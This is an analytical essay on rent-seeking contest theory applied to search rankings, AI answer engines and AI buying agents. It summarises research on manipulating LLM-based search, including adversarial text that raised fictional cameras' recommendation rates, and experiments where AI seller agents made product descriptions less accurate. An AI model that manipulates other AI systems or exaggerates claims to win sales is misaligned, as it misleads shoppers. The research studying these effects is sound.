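Few real evaluators are perfectly predictable, but in a Tullock contest two equal sellers together spend the full value of the prize once r reaches 2. Alcalde and Dahm (2010) prove in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* that a broad class of contests, including those with unequal sellers, has a mixed equilibrium with complete dissipation, even though luck still affects who wins. Kirkegaard (2010) reports in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* that whenever r is at least 2, there is an equilibrium in which each contestant spends the same on average as in the all-pay auction. In that equilibrium, A and B in the first example would still spend $300,000 and $180,000 on average.

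Adding a little noise to a very decisive evaluator may therefore not reduce spending. Between equal sellers, average total spending in these equilibria stays at V when r drops from 10 to 3, and falls only when r is below 2.

The budgets themselves differ, however. Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, proves that if r is above 2 but finite, sellers in a symmetric equilibrium choose from an infinite list of separate amounts that get closer and closer to zero. When r = 3, a seller spends about 60% of the prize 79% of the time, 14% of the prize 14% of the time, and smaller amounts otherwise. Ewerhart attributes the gaps to the disadvantage of being "halfhearted". A budget of 30% of the prize is too small to do well against a rival that spends heavily and larger than necessary against one that spends very little.

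The sellers' total spending equals the prize V on average, but it can exceed V in a single contest. In an all-pay auction between two equal sellers, this happens half the time. With r = 3, Ewerhart's numbers imply that it happens about 63% of the time, because total spending exceeds V whenever both sellers choose the largest amount.

### Sellers who know only their own strength

These results assume each seller knows exactly how strong its rivals are. A headphone maker knows how often its own hinges break, but it probably has to guess how often its rivals' hinges do.

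When values are public, total spending falls as one of two equal contestants becomes stronger. Kirkegaard shows that even a small amount of private information can reverse this result. In Kirkegaard's model, each contestant privately knows its own value, drawn from a known range. If one contestant's range becomes slightly wider than the other's, both spend more on average.

For example, suppose each of two sellers has a value equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $800,000. They spend about $267,000 in total. If the top of one seller's range rises to $1 million, the total rises to about $295,000, according to Kirkegaard's formula. But when both sellers are known to have values of $800,000, they spend $800,000 in total, and this falls to $720,000 if one value rises to $1 million. Small differences between sellers therefore won't reliably reduce waste. In both models, the weaker seller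 spends almost nothing when the other is vastly stronger.

Private information also lets sellers keep some of the prize. Equal sellers with known values make no profit in an all-pay auction, but if their values are private, a strong seller can profit because it will often face a weak one.

### The share of the benefit that signaling uses up

In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik study contestants who spend money to reveal their own quality. Unlike a fixed scoring rule, the evaluator infers quality from what contestants do. For example, it might infer that a company with an elaborate set of test certificates makes good headphones. Economists call such an action a signal if it is cheaper for better contestants, and its cost is waste if the action does nothing else for users.

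Let θ be a seller's quality, which only the seller knows. If the evaluator believes that the quality is θ, the seller gains

sθ^β

where s is the stakes and β measures how steeply the reward rises with perceived quality. If β = 2, a seller that appears twice as good gains four times as much. An action a costs a seller of quality θ

D(a)/θ^σ

where D(a) is the difficulty of the action and σ measures the cost advantage of better sellers. If σ = 1, a seller with twice the quality pays half as much for the same action.

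Frankel and Kartik look at a separating equilibrium, in which every level of quality leads to a different action, so the evaluator can work out each seller's quality exactly. The waste ratio is the seller's spending divided by what it would gain if it could prove its quality for free. It equals

β/(β + σ)

for every seller, whatever its quality.

The proof has three steps. The lowest-quality seller does nothing, since the evaluator will recognize it anyway. Every other seller could take a slightly harder action and pass for slightly better, so in equilibrium the extra cost must just equal the extra gain. If D(θ) is the difficulty of the action that a seller of quality θ chooses, the condition is

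D′(θ)/θ^σ = sβθ^(β − 1)

Multiplying both sides by θ^σ and adding up from zero gives

D(θ) = sβθ^(β + σ)/(β + σ)

The seller's own cost is this difficulty divided by θ^σ, which is sθ^β · β/(β + σ). This cost is a fraction β/(β + σ) of the gain, sθ^β.

The share of the benefit that sellers waste depends on neither the stakes nor the shape of the difficulty function. If certificates take twice as much work to obtain, each seller obtains fewer of them, and the evaluator learns to treat a smaller collection as a sign of the same quality. Each seller still does the same total work. Frankel and Kartik apply this to college admissions. Making a standardized test harder or easier for all students may change how far they go in preparing for it without changing the share of the benefit they waste.

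Halving the stakes halves both the gain and the spending, so sellers waste fewer dollars but the same proportion of what they could have gained. Doubling all the gains and costs together is like changing the currency, so it can't affect anyone's choices or the waste ratio. Since the level of costs alone doesn't affect the ratio, the level of gains can't either.

### Tournaments and the runner-up

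When one prize goes to the seller with the highest perceived quality, the number of rivals determines β. Suppose N sellers have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller of quality θ is better than any one rival with probability θ, so it wins with probability θ^(N − 1). Thus β = N − 1, and if σ = 1, the waste ratio is

(N − 1)/N

With ten sellers and a $1 million prize, a seller of quality 0.9 wins 39% of the time. That chance is worth about $387,000, and the seller spends 90% of that amount, or $349,000. A seller of quality 0.5 wins one contest in 512 and spends about $1,760. Together, the ten sellers spend $900,000 on average, the same as ten equal sellers in the Tullock lottery.

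Frankel and Kartik also find a simple interpretation of the result. A seller's waste ratio equals the expected strength of its closest rival, as a fraction of the seller's own strength, when the seller wins. (Strength here means θ^σ, which is quality when σ = 1.) If a seller has nine rivals and all of them are worse, the best of them is on average 90% as good. Similarly, the leader in the headstart example kept only the value of its lead.

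This explains why more rivals increase waste. As the field grows, every seller is more likely to have a close rival, and the sellers' total spending approaches the full value of the prizes. Waste also rises when more sellers are near the top in quality. If the chance of a rival being worse than θ is θ³ instead of θ, ten sellers waste 96%. If better sellers instead have a steeper cost advantage, with σ = 3, ten sellers with the original distribution of quality waste 75%.

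The waste ratio falls when the assistant recommends more sellers. If it recommends m of the N sellers and each recommendation is worth the same, a seller of the highest possible quality wastes 1 − m/N of its gain when qualities are evenly spread and σ = 1. With ten sellers, that is 90% for one recommendation, 80% for two and 50% for five. A seller that expects to be near the top has less reason to prove exactly how good it is when second place also wins a recommendation.

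Rising costs affect this model differently from Tullock's. If costs rise with the square of effort, ten equal sellers in the Tullock lottery spend 45% of the prize, and adding rivals never pushes that share above 50%, because luck weakens the incentive to add effort. In the signaling tournament, rising costs make no difference, and a large enough field of sellers wastes almost the whole prize.

In return for this spending, the evaluator always picks the best seller. In the all-pay auction with known values, by contrast, seller B won 30% of the time even though it valued the prize less. Whether better choices justify the spending depends on how much the sellers differ. Frankel and Kartik examine this by comparing signaling with having no contest.

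### What the formula assumes

The waste ratio is unaffected by difficulty and stakes only if costs are multiplicative, meaning a harder task raises everyone's cost by the same percentage. Frankel and Kartik give examples where this fails. In one, the cost advantage of better sellers grows with effort. Higher stakes then push everyone to effort levels where better sellers are much more efficient, and the waste ratio falls from one-half toward one-third. In another, the advantage fades at high effort, and the waste ratio rises from one-half toward one.

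The second example may describe product listings better. A basic page of true and attractive facts is easier to write for a company with good headphones than for one with bad headphones. But once both have a decent page, further polishing probably takes them about the same effort. If so, a more valuable prize leads sellers to put their effort mainly into polishing. In Frankel and Kartik's example, raising the stakes about tenfold can increase waste from 67% to 90%.

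The formula also requires full separation, meaning that sellers of different quality take different actions. If they take the same action, the evaluator can't tell them apart, but spending may be lower. An operator that sorted products into a few broad grades would encourage this.

With full separation, the waste ratio in the basic single-seller model does not depend on how likely each level of quality was to begin with. Even if the evaluator is 99% sure that a pair of headphones is excellent, the maker has to provide the full proof, because doing less would make the evaluator believe that the headphones are worse. If the evaluator knew the quality for certain, waste would drop to zero. In the headstart model, by contrast, each increase in the lead saves some money. That model seems the better guide for a ranking system that adds separate evidence of quality to the score, since a weak listing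 doesn't erase that evidence.

Finally, the model gives each seller a single trait, so the seller with the best headphones always has the lowest signaling cost. If skill at impressing the evaluator is a separate trait, a high score might come from a good product or from a good optimization team. Frankel and Kartik note that this mixture muddles the information and could break the invariance to difficulty.

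### AI tools and the cost advantage of better sellers

A tool that mainly helps sellers of poor products lowers σ and increases waste, unlike one that cuts every seller's costs equally. Language models could plausibly have this effect, because they can write fluent, well-organized text about bad headphones as easily as about good ones.

Suppose that without the tool, a seller with half another's quality pays twice as much for the same signal, so σ = 1. With the tool, it pays only 19% more, so σ is about 0.25. In a tournament between two sellers with evenly spread qualities, total spending rises from 50% to 80% of the prize. With ten sellers, it rises from 90% to 97%. Shrinking the cost advantage matters most when there are few sellers, because they keep more of the prize without the tool.

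AI could also increase σ. If an evaluator can check claims against return rates or durability tests, a sturdy pair passes without special effort, while the seller of a flimsy pair has to spend heavily on deception. Frankel and Kartik recommend this kind of change over making tests uniformly harder. They compare it with signals in nature, which biologists think can be easy for healthy animals to produce and prohibitively hard for unhealthy ones. With ten sellers, σ would have to reach 9 to bring waste down to 50%. The seller of a product with half the quality would then have to spend 512 times as much for the same signal.

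As long as sellers of better headphones keep some cost advantage, the separating equilibrium still identifies the seller with the best headphones, even if the sellers waste almost the whole prize. If the advantage disappears, sellers of bad headphones can copy anything that sellers of good ones do at the same cost, so spending can't reveal quality. A well-designed evaluator would then ignore the signal, and sellers would have no reason to pay for it. An evaluator that kept picking the highest score would turn the contest back into an all-pay auction between equals. For ten sellers with σ = 1 at the start, the waste would rise only from 90% to 100% of the prize, but the chance that the best headphones win would fall from 100% to 10%.

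## Search engines and AI answers

The all-pay auction with a headstart also describes an older contest, in which websites compete for the top of the search results. Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing a website so that it ranks higher, and some of it does nothing for visitors. *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing* (Berman and Katona, 2013) gives the example of the American retailer JCPenney, whose links suddenly climbed to the top of the results for words such as "dresses" and "bedding" in the 2010 holiday season. Its SEO contractor had gamed the ranking, and Google eventually punished the company.

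### When manipulation improves a ranking

Berman and Katona (2010), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings*, modeled this kind of manipulation as an all-pay auction with noise and headstarts. A search engine measures the quality of each site with some error and publishes the scores. The sites then decide how much to spend on raising them. Site i's final score is

qᵢ + σεᵢ + αbᵢ

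where qᵢ is its quality, σεᵢ is the engine's error, bᵢ is its spending and α is the number of points that a dollar buys. The site with the highest final score gets the only link. Because the error comes before the spending, each site knows how far ahead or behind it is when it chooses its budget.

Suppose seller A's headphones are 10 points better than seller B's, and the engine independently scores each seller 10 points too high or too low with equal probability. Half the time the two errors cancel, and A leads by 10 points. A leads by 30 points another quarter of the time and trails by 10 points the remaining quarter, so without manipulation it wins 75% of the time.

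Now suppose a point costs $50,000, and the link is worth $1 million to A but $500,000 to B. When A leads, B would have to spend at least $500,000 to catch up, so B doesn't try. When A trails, it spends enough to close the gap, and Berman and Katona's formulas imply that it wins 75% of those contests. Overall, A wins 94% of the time. Manipulation corrects most of the engine's mistakes in this case because A, which sells the better headphones, also has more to gain from the link.

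Shoppers benefit, but the sellers' combined average profit falls. A still makes $750,000 on average, while B's average profit drops from $125,000 to zero.

If the link is instead worth $1 million to B and $500,000 to A, A wins only 37.5% of the time. Berman and Katona give the example of a site that attracts visitors with very low prices and then uses their credit card details for fraud. Such a site can outspend an honest one because each visitor is worth more to it.

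Berman and Katona prove that if the link is worth more than 1.5 times as much to the better site as to its rival, some manipulation improves the ranking, however large the engine's errors. When the values are closer together or reversed, manipulation can help only if the errors are small. They expected reversed values to be rare, since sites that earn more from visitors can afford better content. They were more cautious in their 2013 article, which allows for deceptive sellers with low quality and high margins.

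The outcome also depends on the price of manipulation. If a point cost more than $100,000 in the first example, A would never pay to make up a 10-point gap, and the engine's mistakes would go uncorrected. If points were almost free, the engine's information about quality would hardly affect who won. A would again win about 75% of the time, and the sellers would together spend about $375,000 on average, compared with $219,000 when a point costs $50,000. Cheap AI writing tools could therefore do harm, as in the earlier headstart example, even when the better seller has more to gain.

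### The effect of advertising

In the 2013 version, luck also affects the scores after the sites choose their efforts, and the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort. A small amount of manipulation still improves the ranking if quality and value are perfectly correlated, and harms it if they are perfectly negatively correlated. Berman and Katona conclude that search engines should fight manipulation hardest when they already measure quality well.

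They also add an advertising link, which changes the result. Suppose both sites can afford the advertisement and people can easily check a second link. A low-quality site then gains nothing from the top unpaid link when a better site is one click away, because visitors buy from the better site instead. The high-quality site does gain from the unpaid link, because it no longer has to pay for the advertisement. Manipulation therefore favors the better site, even if each sale is worth more to its rival.

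The search engine loses advertising revenue in this model. In a later draft of the 2010 paper, Berman and Katona had found that optimization often increased the engine's revenue, so the loss seems to depend on the model's details. The benefit to users depends on their willingness to look further. A shopper who accepts an AI assistant's single recommendation never sees the alternative, which makes the top place valuable to a bad seller again.

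### Spending on optimization instead of content

In Berman and Katona's 2010 paper, two sites that value the link equally can also pay for better content before the SEO contest begins. If the engine measures quality perfectly and nobody can manipulate it, the sites are in an ordinary all-pay auction. On average, their combined spending equals the full value of the link, but visitors get better pages. Once manipulation is possible, each site compares the cost of a point of quality with how much it will save in the SEO contest.

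For example, suppose the link is worth $1 million to each site, the engine's errors are still 10 points either way, and a point of manipulation costs $50,000. Half the time, the errors put one site 20 points ahead. Catching up would cost the other site the full $1 million, so neither spends anything. The other half of the time, the errors cancel, and each extra point of quality gives a site a head start worth $50,000. A point of quality is worth only $25,000 on average. If adding a point costs more than that, neither site improves its content, although both will pay $50,000 a point for manipulation when the scores are close.

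In this example, a less accurate evaluator discourages investment in quality because luck decides more contests. With errors between 5 and 10 points, the sites would pay up to $37,500 for a point of quality. They would also pay more if better content made each visitor more valuable, for instance by turning more visitors into customers. This part of the analysis covers only a simple case with two sites and is not in the published article. It shows how manipulation can crowd out content but does not estimate how often this happens.

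### Rewriting pages for AI answers

An AI answer engine typically uses a conventional search engine to retrieve pages, then gives them to a language model that writes an answer and cites its sources. A publisher can try to influence either step or both. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a page affects the writing step. It used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents from six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. The nine rewriting methods included adding statistics or quotations, adopting a more authoritative tone, and putting a summary for the language model at the top of the page. It measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite.

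Most methods had very little effect. With GPT-4o mini writing the answers, only three of the 54 combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant gain, and all three were for product recommendations. The largest gain came from the added summary, which moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average. It raised 26% of them, lowered 13% and left 61% where they were. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain, and every method lowered the average position of retail products.

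The order in which the language model received the pages mattered much more than rewriting them. Moving a retail product to the front raised it by 2.77 places with GPT-4o mini, nearly eight times the gain from the best rewrite. If pages that rank high in search results also go near the front of the model's input, the older contest over search rankings still decides much of the outcome.

These results seem to conflict with the 2024 paper that introduced the term GEO, which reported gains in visibility of up to about 40%. Martinez's critical survey of 45 studies, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), explains that the two papers measured different things. The 40% figure is an increase in the share of the answer that the model attributed to a page, after the researchers had given the model that page and four others. A page can contribute more words to an answer without moving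 up in the order of citations.

Puerto and colleagues then increased the number of publishers using the same method from one of ten to all ten, and the average gain for those using it fell steadily toward zero. Some of this decline was unavoidable, because a page can move up only if another moves down. The same would happen if the rewrites made every page much better for readers, so the test does not show that the rewriting was useless. The test also used small models from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

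### Rewriting to avoid falling behind

Even if publishers can't all gain visibility, each may have to rewrite its pages to avoid losing it to the others. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Beyond the Vacuum*. For each of 1,000 test queries, they gave a language model five pages, including one target page. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rewrite between zero and four of the other pages. A page's visibility score was the percentage of the answer attributed to it, with extra weight for early sentences, so five equally visible pages would each score 20.

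When gpt-oss-120b also wrote the answers, an unchanged target page scored 20.03 if no rival rewrote and averaged 17.99 across all five levels of rival rewriting. Excluding the level with no rewriting, the average was about 17.5. With Meta's Llama 3.3, the five-level average was 19.16, compared with 20.18 when no rival rewrote, which is half the drop seen with gpt-oss-120b.

This loss makes optimization defensive. With gpt-oss-120b, adding statistics to the target page raised its score by 3.1 points when rivals did nothing, and by 3.7 points on average across the five levels. The benefit did not shrink, but the page's final score was lower, at 21.65 instead of 23.08. When all four rivals had rewritten, simple methods like this one left the target less visible than it had been before anyone rewrote. A publisher that tests its page with and without the rewrite will correctly conclude that rewriting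 helps, even though the group would save money if everyone stopped.

The researchers also built a system that reads the rival pages and chooses a combination of 15 rewriting methods. The target page, the only one using the system, scored 32.62 against unchanged rivals and 29.93 on average across the five levels. If all five pages used it, their average score would have to return to about 20, and the publishers would have paid for five copies.

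Its rewrites may also have made the pages less reliable. An AI judge's average score for faithfulness fell from 8.29 to 4.90, although its score for covering the key points rose from 6.60 to 7.48. Sourirajan and colleagues note that the faithfulness score penalizes any departure from the original text, including true additions. Some of the drop may reflect useful new information, but the test can't show how much.

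### Ranking and quality over twenty rounds

Publishers can also keep rewriting as they learn what ranks well. In *CHASE*, a simulation by Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), pages went through 20 rounds of rewriting in the same six domains as C-SEO Bench, with 20 queries per domain. In every round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the pages for each query. A statistical model then picked the five features, such as word count or the number of paragraphs, that best distinguished the top 10% of pages from the rest. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote about 29% of the other pages to bring them closer to the top pages on those features. Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each page for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

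The researchers tracked the correlation between a page's quality score and its closeness to the winning features. It fell in all six domains from start to end, by 0.018 for books, 0.107 for web questions and 0.068 on average. The correlation was already weak at the start, averaging about 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the average fall removed more than half of it. The decline was uneven, and in news the correlation was higher after 15 rounds than at the start before dropping sharply by round 20.

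A control experiment tested whether rewriting alone caused the decline. The model rewrote text in the same way, but toward randomly chosen features instead of the winning ones. In the three domains the control covered (retail, debates and news), the correlation fell by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.072 in the main simulation. This suggests that pursuing the ranking caused most of the decline. The comparison is imperfect because the control left out the other domains, and its correlation in debates was already close to zero at the start.

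Average quality across the six domains barely changed, going from 2.82 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. It rose for retail and fell for books. A page that never reached the top would have been selected for rewriting about six times in 20 rounds, so a lot of rewriting had almost no effect on quality. This is partly because the rewriting model had instructions to preserve the facts, invent nothing and keep each page about the same length. It could hardly have added the research or product testing that would make a page much more useful.

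The creators in the simulation also copy the features of recent winners without considering whether their rivals will do the same or whether another rewrite is worth the effort. *CHASE* therefore shows what imitation can do to a ranking signal, but it doesn't test the contest models' predictions about spending. The ranking model stays fixed for all 20 rounds, whereas the operator of a real search engine could update theirs when a feature stopped indicating quality.

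### When rivals might hold back

Some manipulation can reduce the total number of recommendations that sellers compete for. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* reports experiments in which text designed to sway Bing raised the recommendation rate of fictional cameras from 34% to 59%, slightly above that of real cameras from established brands. But when several of four competing pages contained such text, the language model Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything, so sellers in this prisoner's dilemma lost recommendations that no rival gained.

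The researchers controlled all the manipulated pages in this test and asked the search engines to look on the researchers' own website. The results show how the systems reacted to competing manipulation, but not how often sellers attempt it or how often manipulated pages appear in ordinary searches.

In a single round, no seller has a reason to refrain from manipulating the search engine, but repeated competition can provide one. Xiyang Hu's *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* models when this happens. Two sellers divide a market in every period. Manipulation costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one seller succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its normal value because users get worse answers.

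Suppose the market is worth $1 million per period, manipulation costs $50,000 and succeeds half the time, and β is 0.4. The table shows a seller's average profit in one period.

| | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller holds back | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Seller manipulates | $700,000 | $375,000 |

Now suppose each seller holds back until the other manipulates, and then manipulates forever. The first to manipulate gains $200,000 immediately but loses $125,000 in every later period. Let δ be the value today of a dollar received next period, and measure c as a share of the market. Holding back is worthwhile if

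δ ≥ (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

which is about 0.62 in this example. If manipulation cost $100,000, the threshold would fall to 0.46. It also falls if mutual manipulation does more damage to the market, because the sellers then have more to lose.

If a period is a month, almost any established company values next month's dollar at more than 62 cents, so impatience may be less of an obstacle than the difficulty of detecting manipulation. The model assumes that each seller can see whether the other has manipulated, but real sellers usually see only rankings, citations and traffic. Hu acknowledges that such unclear signals would make restraint harder to sustain. The threat also does little to deter a seller that can close its account and return under a new name.

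Defenses that make manipulation less likely to succeed can backfire in this model. Manipulation that rarely works does less damage when both sellers use it, so the threat of retaliation is weaker. Suppose β is still 0.4, δ is 0.6, and each percentage point of success costs $1,000. The sellers then hold back only if manipulation works more than about 56% of the time, so reducing the success rate from 90% to 30% would lead them to start manipulating.

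If sellers can choose how strongly to manipulate, the most profitable success rate in this example is 28%. A defense that limits success to 50% would then have no effect, which Hu calls a "futile defense region". Raising the cost of manipulation does not have this drawback. These results assume that two sellers watch each other and retaliate permanently, so they are a poor reason to leave an evaluator easy to manipulate.

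### Evidence from the live web

In all these AI experiments except the tests on Bing and Perplexity, the language model received a fixed set of pages. On the live web, an answer engine might not search at all, and if it does, it still has to find the page. Martinez cites an audit in which ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs, so publishers had no citation to compete for in those answers.

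Rewriting can also make a page harder to find. Martinez describes a test, SAGEO Arena, that included retrieval from 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the main text of pages reduced their presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%. A publisher could therefore lose visibility by paying for a rewrite that had worked well in a test with a fixed set of pages, even if no rival responded.

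Field evidence from 2026 is limited. Martinez reports a study of one website that optimized some of its pages for AI answers. Visits from ChatGPT to the site rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unoptimized pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After adjusting for this growth, the study estimated that optimization had multiplied visits by 1.82. Applying the same method to earlier dates, when there should have been no effect, made this estimate look less certain. A company study reported 20% more traffic than a control group after a large deployment, but gave too little detail about the groups and the intervention to support a general estimate.

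Both studies suggest that optimization can benefit the publisher that does it, but neither shows whether the extra visits would otherwise have gone to rivals. Drawing on research up to July 2026, Martinez concludes more broadly that changing a page can alter how a model uses it once the model has the page. None of the 45 studies found a technique that consistently affects, over time and across platforms, whether people discover a page or what they do afterward.

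The simulations support part of the contest theory by showing that one publisher's gain can be another's loss and that rivals' rewriting can hurt an unchanged page. But C-SEO Bench, *Beyond the Vacuum* and *CHASE* do not make publishers weigh the cost of rewriting against the value of a citation, so they cannot show what share of that value publishers would spend competing for it. A field experiment could come closer to measuring this by varying how many competing publishers optimize their pages and recording their costs, their traffic and the usefulness of the answers. Martinez recommends the first part of this design, with the share of optimized pages set at several levels from none to all.

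## Marketplaces and AI buying agents

A buying agent can complete a purchase instead of just sending a shopper to a website, so its choice is worth a whole sale to the seller. Shoppers are using AI more, though they often don't let it buy for them. AI tools sent 62% more visits to online shops in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to Adobe figures reported by Digital Commerce 360. Those visitors brought in 53% more revenue per visit than other shoppers, although search engines still sent more people. In an August 2026 survey reported by Practical Ecommerce, 24% of American online buyers planned to start their holiday shopping on an AI platform, up from 17% in 2025. The consultancy Bain commissioned the survey and is a partner of Anthropic, which sells AI models.

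### How a listing becomes a contest entry

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test what influences AI buying agents. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as toothpaste or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The agent was given the titles, prices, average ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored", and had to buy one product that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, review counts and labels so they could tell which of these changed the agent's choice.

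They then fitted a softmax rule to the choices. If a product has an average rating R, N reviews and a price P, its chance of being picked is proportional to

B × exp(gR) × Nʳ / Pᵗ

where B covers its position, its labels and the appeal of the product itself, and g, r and t measure how strongly the agent reacts to ratings, reviews and price. A listing therefore enters several contests at once. Ratings work as in the softmax rule, where differences matter, while reviews and prices work as in Tullock's rule, where ratios matter.

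The table applies the estimates for three models to a product that starts with a 10% chance.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Listing moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
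| Platform adds an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Platform adds a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Only some of these changes help shoppers. A price cut helps because the buyer keeps the money. A better position changes nothing about the product, yet with Claude Sonnet 4 it raises the chance of a sale far more than a 10% discount. The effect persisted when the agents were told to ignore position, and also when they received a plain text list instead of a screenshot.

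The agents also sometimes failed to pick a slightly better listing. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a worse one 28.7% of the time. A seller who makes a slightly better product can't count on an agent to pick it.

### Why demand may concentrate

When a million people ask the same model to choose a product, the way it chooses affects all their purchases. Suppose 55% of shoppers slightly prefer one pair of headphones and 45% slightly prefer another. If they choose for themselves, their purchases will split 55 to 45. An agent that looks for the pair most people would like could recommend the first to everyone, and the second maker would lose its 45% share over a small difference in taste.

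How sales are divided among sellers depends on how random the agent's choices are. If each choice is a separate draw, a seller with a 20% chance each time will get very close to 20% of a million sales, and the Tullock and softmax formulas then describe each seller's share of the market. If the agent gives every shopper the same answer, the best-scoring listing takes all the sales, as in an all-pay auction.

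Allouah and colleagues found something in between. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while the other two agents each bought it about 25% of the time. If all shoppers used Claude Sonnet 4, that watch would make up 45% of sales on the page. If they were split evenly among the three agents, it would make up about 32%. The agents never bought some of the stapler brands. The instructions probably contributed to this concentration, because they specified a product that would suit a typical person and included no details about the individual buyer. Agents that know their users' tastes might spread purchases more widely.

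Using several models does not help where they all give the same answer. The technology publication Latent Space asked a range of frontier models for recommendations in 161 product categories, and in 28 of them every model gave the same top recommendation. Models also tended to recommend coding tools made by their own developers, with some exceptions. A tool favored in this way has a head start that its rivals may be unable to match by improving their product.

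A favored seller's position can also be short-lived. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares in the mock shop shifted substantially, and the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top row. Sellers that had tailored their listings to the old version would have had to redo them. Frequent updates make each round of optimization less valuable, but they may also lead sellers to pay for more rounds.

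### What a rewritten description is worth

To measure how much a seller gains by optimizing, Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one seller's product description. They showed this AI the page and every product's market share, and told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The buying agent then chose a product 200 times with each description, using the same shuffled product positions for both.

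The rewritten product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the results varied widely. In 18 of the 24 combinations of category and model, the share did not change significantly. In the other six, it rose by between 9 and 24 points. A seller that pays for one rewrite may therefore gain a lot, but will probably see no significant change. It can test the rewrite on the model and try again if the share doesn't rise.

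The gains from rewriting look large when compared with price cuts. For a product that starts with an equal share of one-eighth, the fitted rule implies that the average rewrite was worth as much as a discount of about 13% with Claude Sonnet 4, 24% with GPT-4.1 and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A discount costs the seller money on every sale, whereas the cost of a rewrite barely changes with the number of units sold. Agents that respond to wording could therefore weaken price competition, the kind of competition that most clearly benefits shoppers.

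In a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same broad patterns with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Models still differed in what they bought, and AI-written descriptions could still raise a product's share significantly.

Only one seller in this experiment had help, but on a real marketplace many sellers have it. Amazon says more than 900,000 sellers have used its AI tools for writing listings, and they accept the text with few or no edits about 90% of the time. If these tools help all sellers equally, most of the gains in market share should cancel out. Shoppers would still benefit if the new listings were clearer or more complete.

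### Fake reviews

Sellers were paying for reviews to influence automated marketplace rankings long before buying agents appeared. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The products were of many kinds, and some already had high ratings. Buying reviews increased sales and briefly raised a product's rating and review count. After the sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that the sellers were mostly promoting poor products and that buyers were disappointed.

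Fake reviews could be even more valuable when the shopper is an AI that doesn't read them. The agents in the mock shop saw each product's rating and number of reviews but not the text, so they couldn't notice suspicious wording. According to Allouah and colleagues, an extra 0.1 stars would let a seller raise its price by about a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and two-thirds with GPT-4.1 without losing market share.

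Their estimates also allow a rough calculation of how much sellers might spend. Because the number of reviews, N, enters the fitted rule as Nʳ, buying reviews is a Tullock contest, with r equal to 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If eight sellers launched equally good products and competed only on the number of reviews, at a fixed cost per review, they would together spend 36%, 65% and 44% of the prize, respectively. As in the basic Tullock contest, cheaper reviews would not lower these totals.

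Established sellers would spend less, since their genuine reviews act like the free tickets in the headphone lottery. The calculation also goes beyond the evidence. The researchers moderately varied the review counts of established products and assumed the ratio form without testing it. They did not study new products with hardly any reviews, whose sellers have the most to gain from buying some.

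### A market with ten AI sellers

Tang and colleagues' software-tool market shows what happens when every seller rewrites. It also separates the effect on sellers from the effect on customers. These are easy to confuse, but customers can leave a seller without being worse off.

The researchers searched the Apify store, which sells automated data tools, for "Amazon" and chose ten of the most popular tools, each from a different vendor, then did the same for Instagram. They wrote 360 questions for each platform by combining 30 products or accounts with 12 facts, such as a product's price or an account's number of followers. The tools differed greatly in quality. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions and the second-best 83%, while four could answer none. On Instagram, an agent choosing a tool at random would have succeeded 35% of the time.

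The buying agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each seller received its tool's original description and a real sample of the tool's output, so it had good evidence of what the tool could do. The sellers rewrote their descriptions before each of 19 rounds, and their instructions did not mention honesty or exaggeration.

All five seller models made the descriptions less accurate. On average, the vendors' own descriptions of the Amazon tools each promised 0.4 facts that the tool failed to return for most products. By the last five rounds, the average had risen to between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the models, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers called this toolflation, by analogy with inflation, because each claim is worth less as claims multiply.

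The table shows what happened to the best tool on each platform, averaged over the two buying agents.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share on Amazon | Best tool's share on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The original vendors | 63% | 80% |
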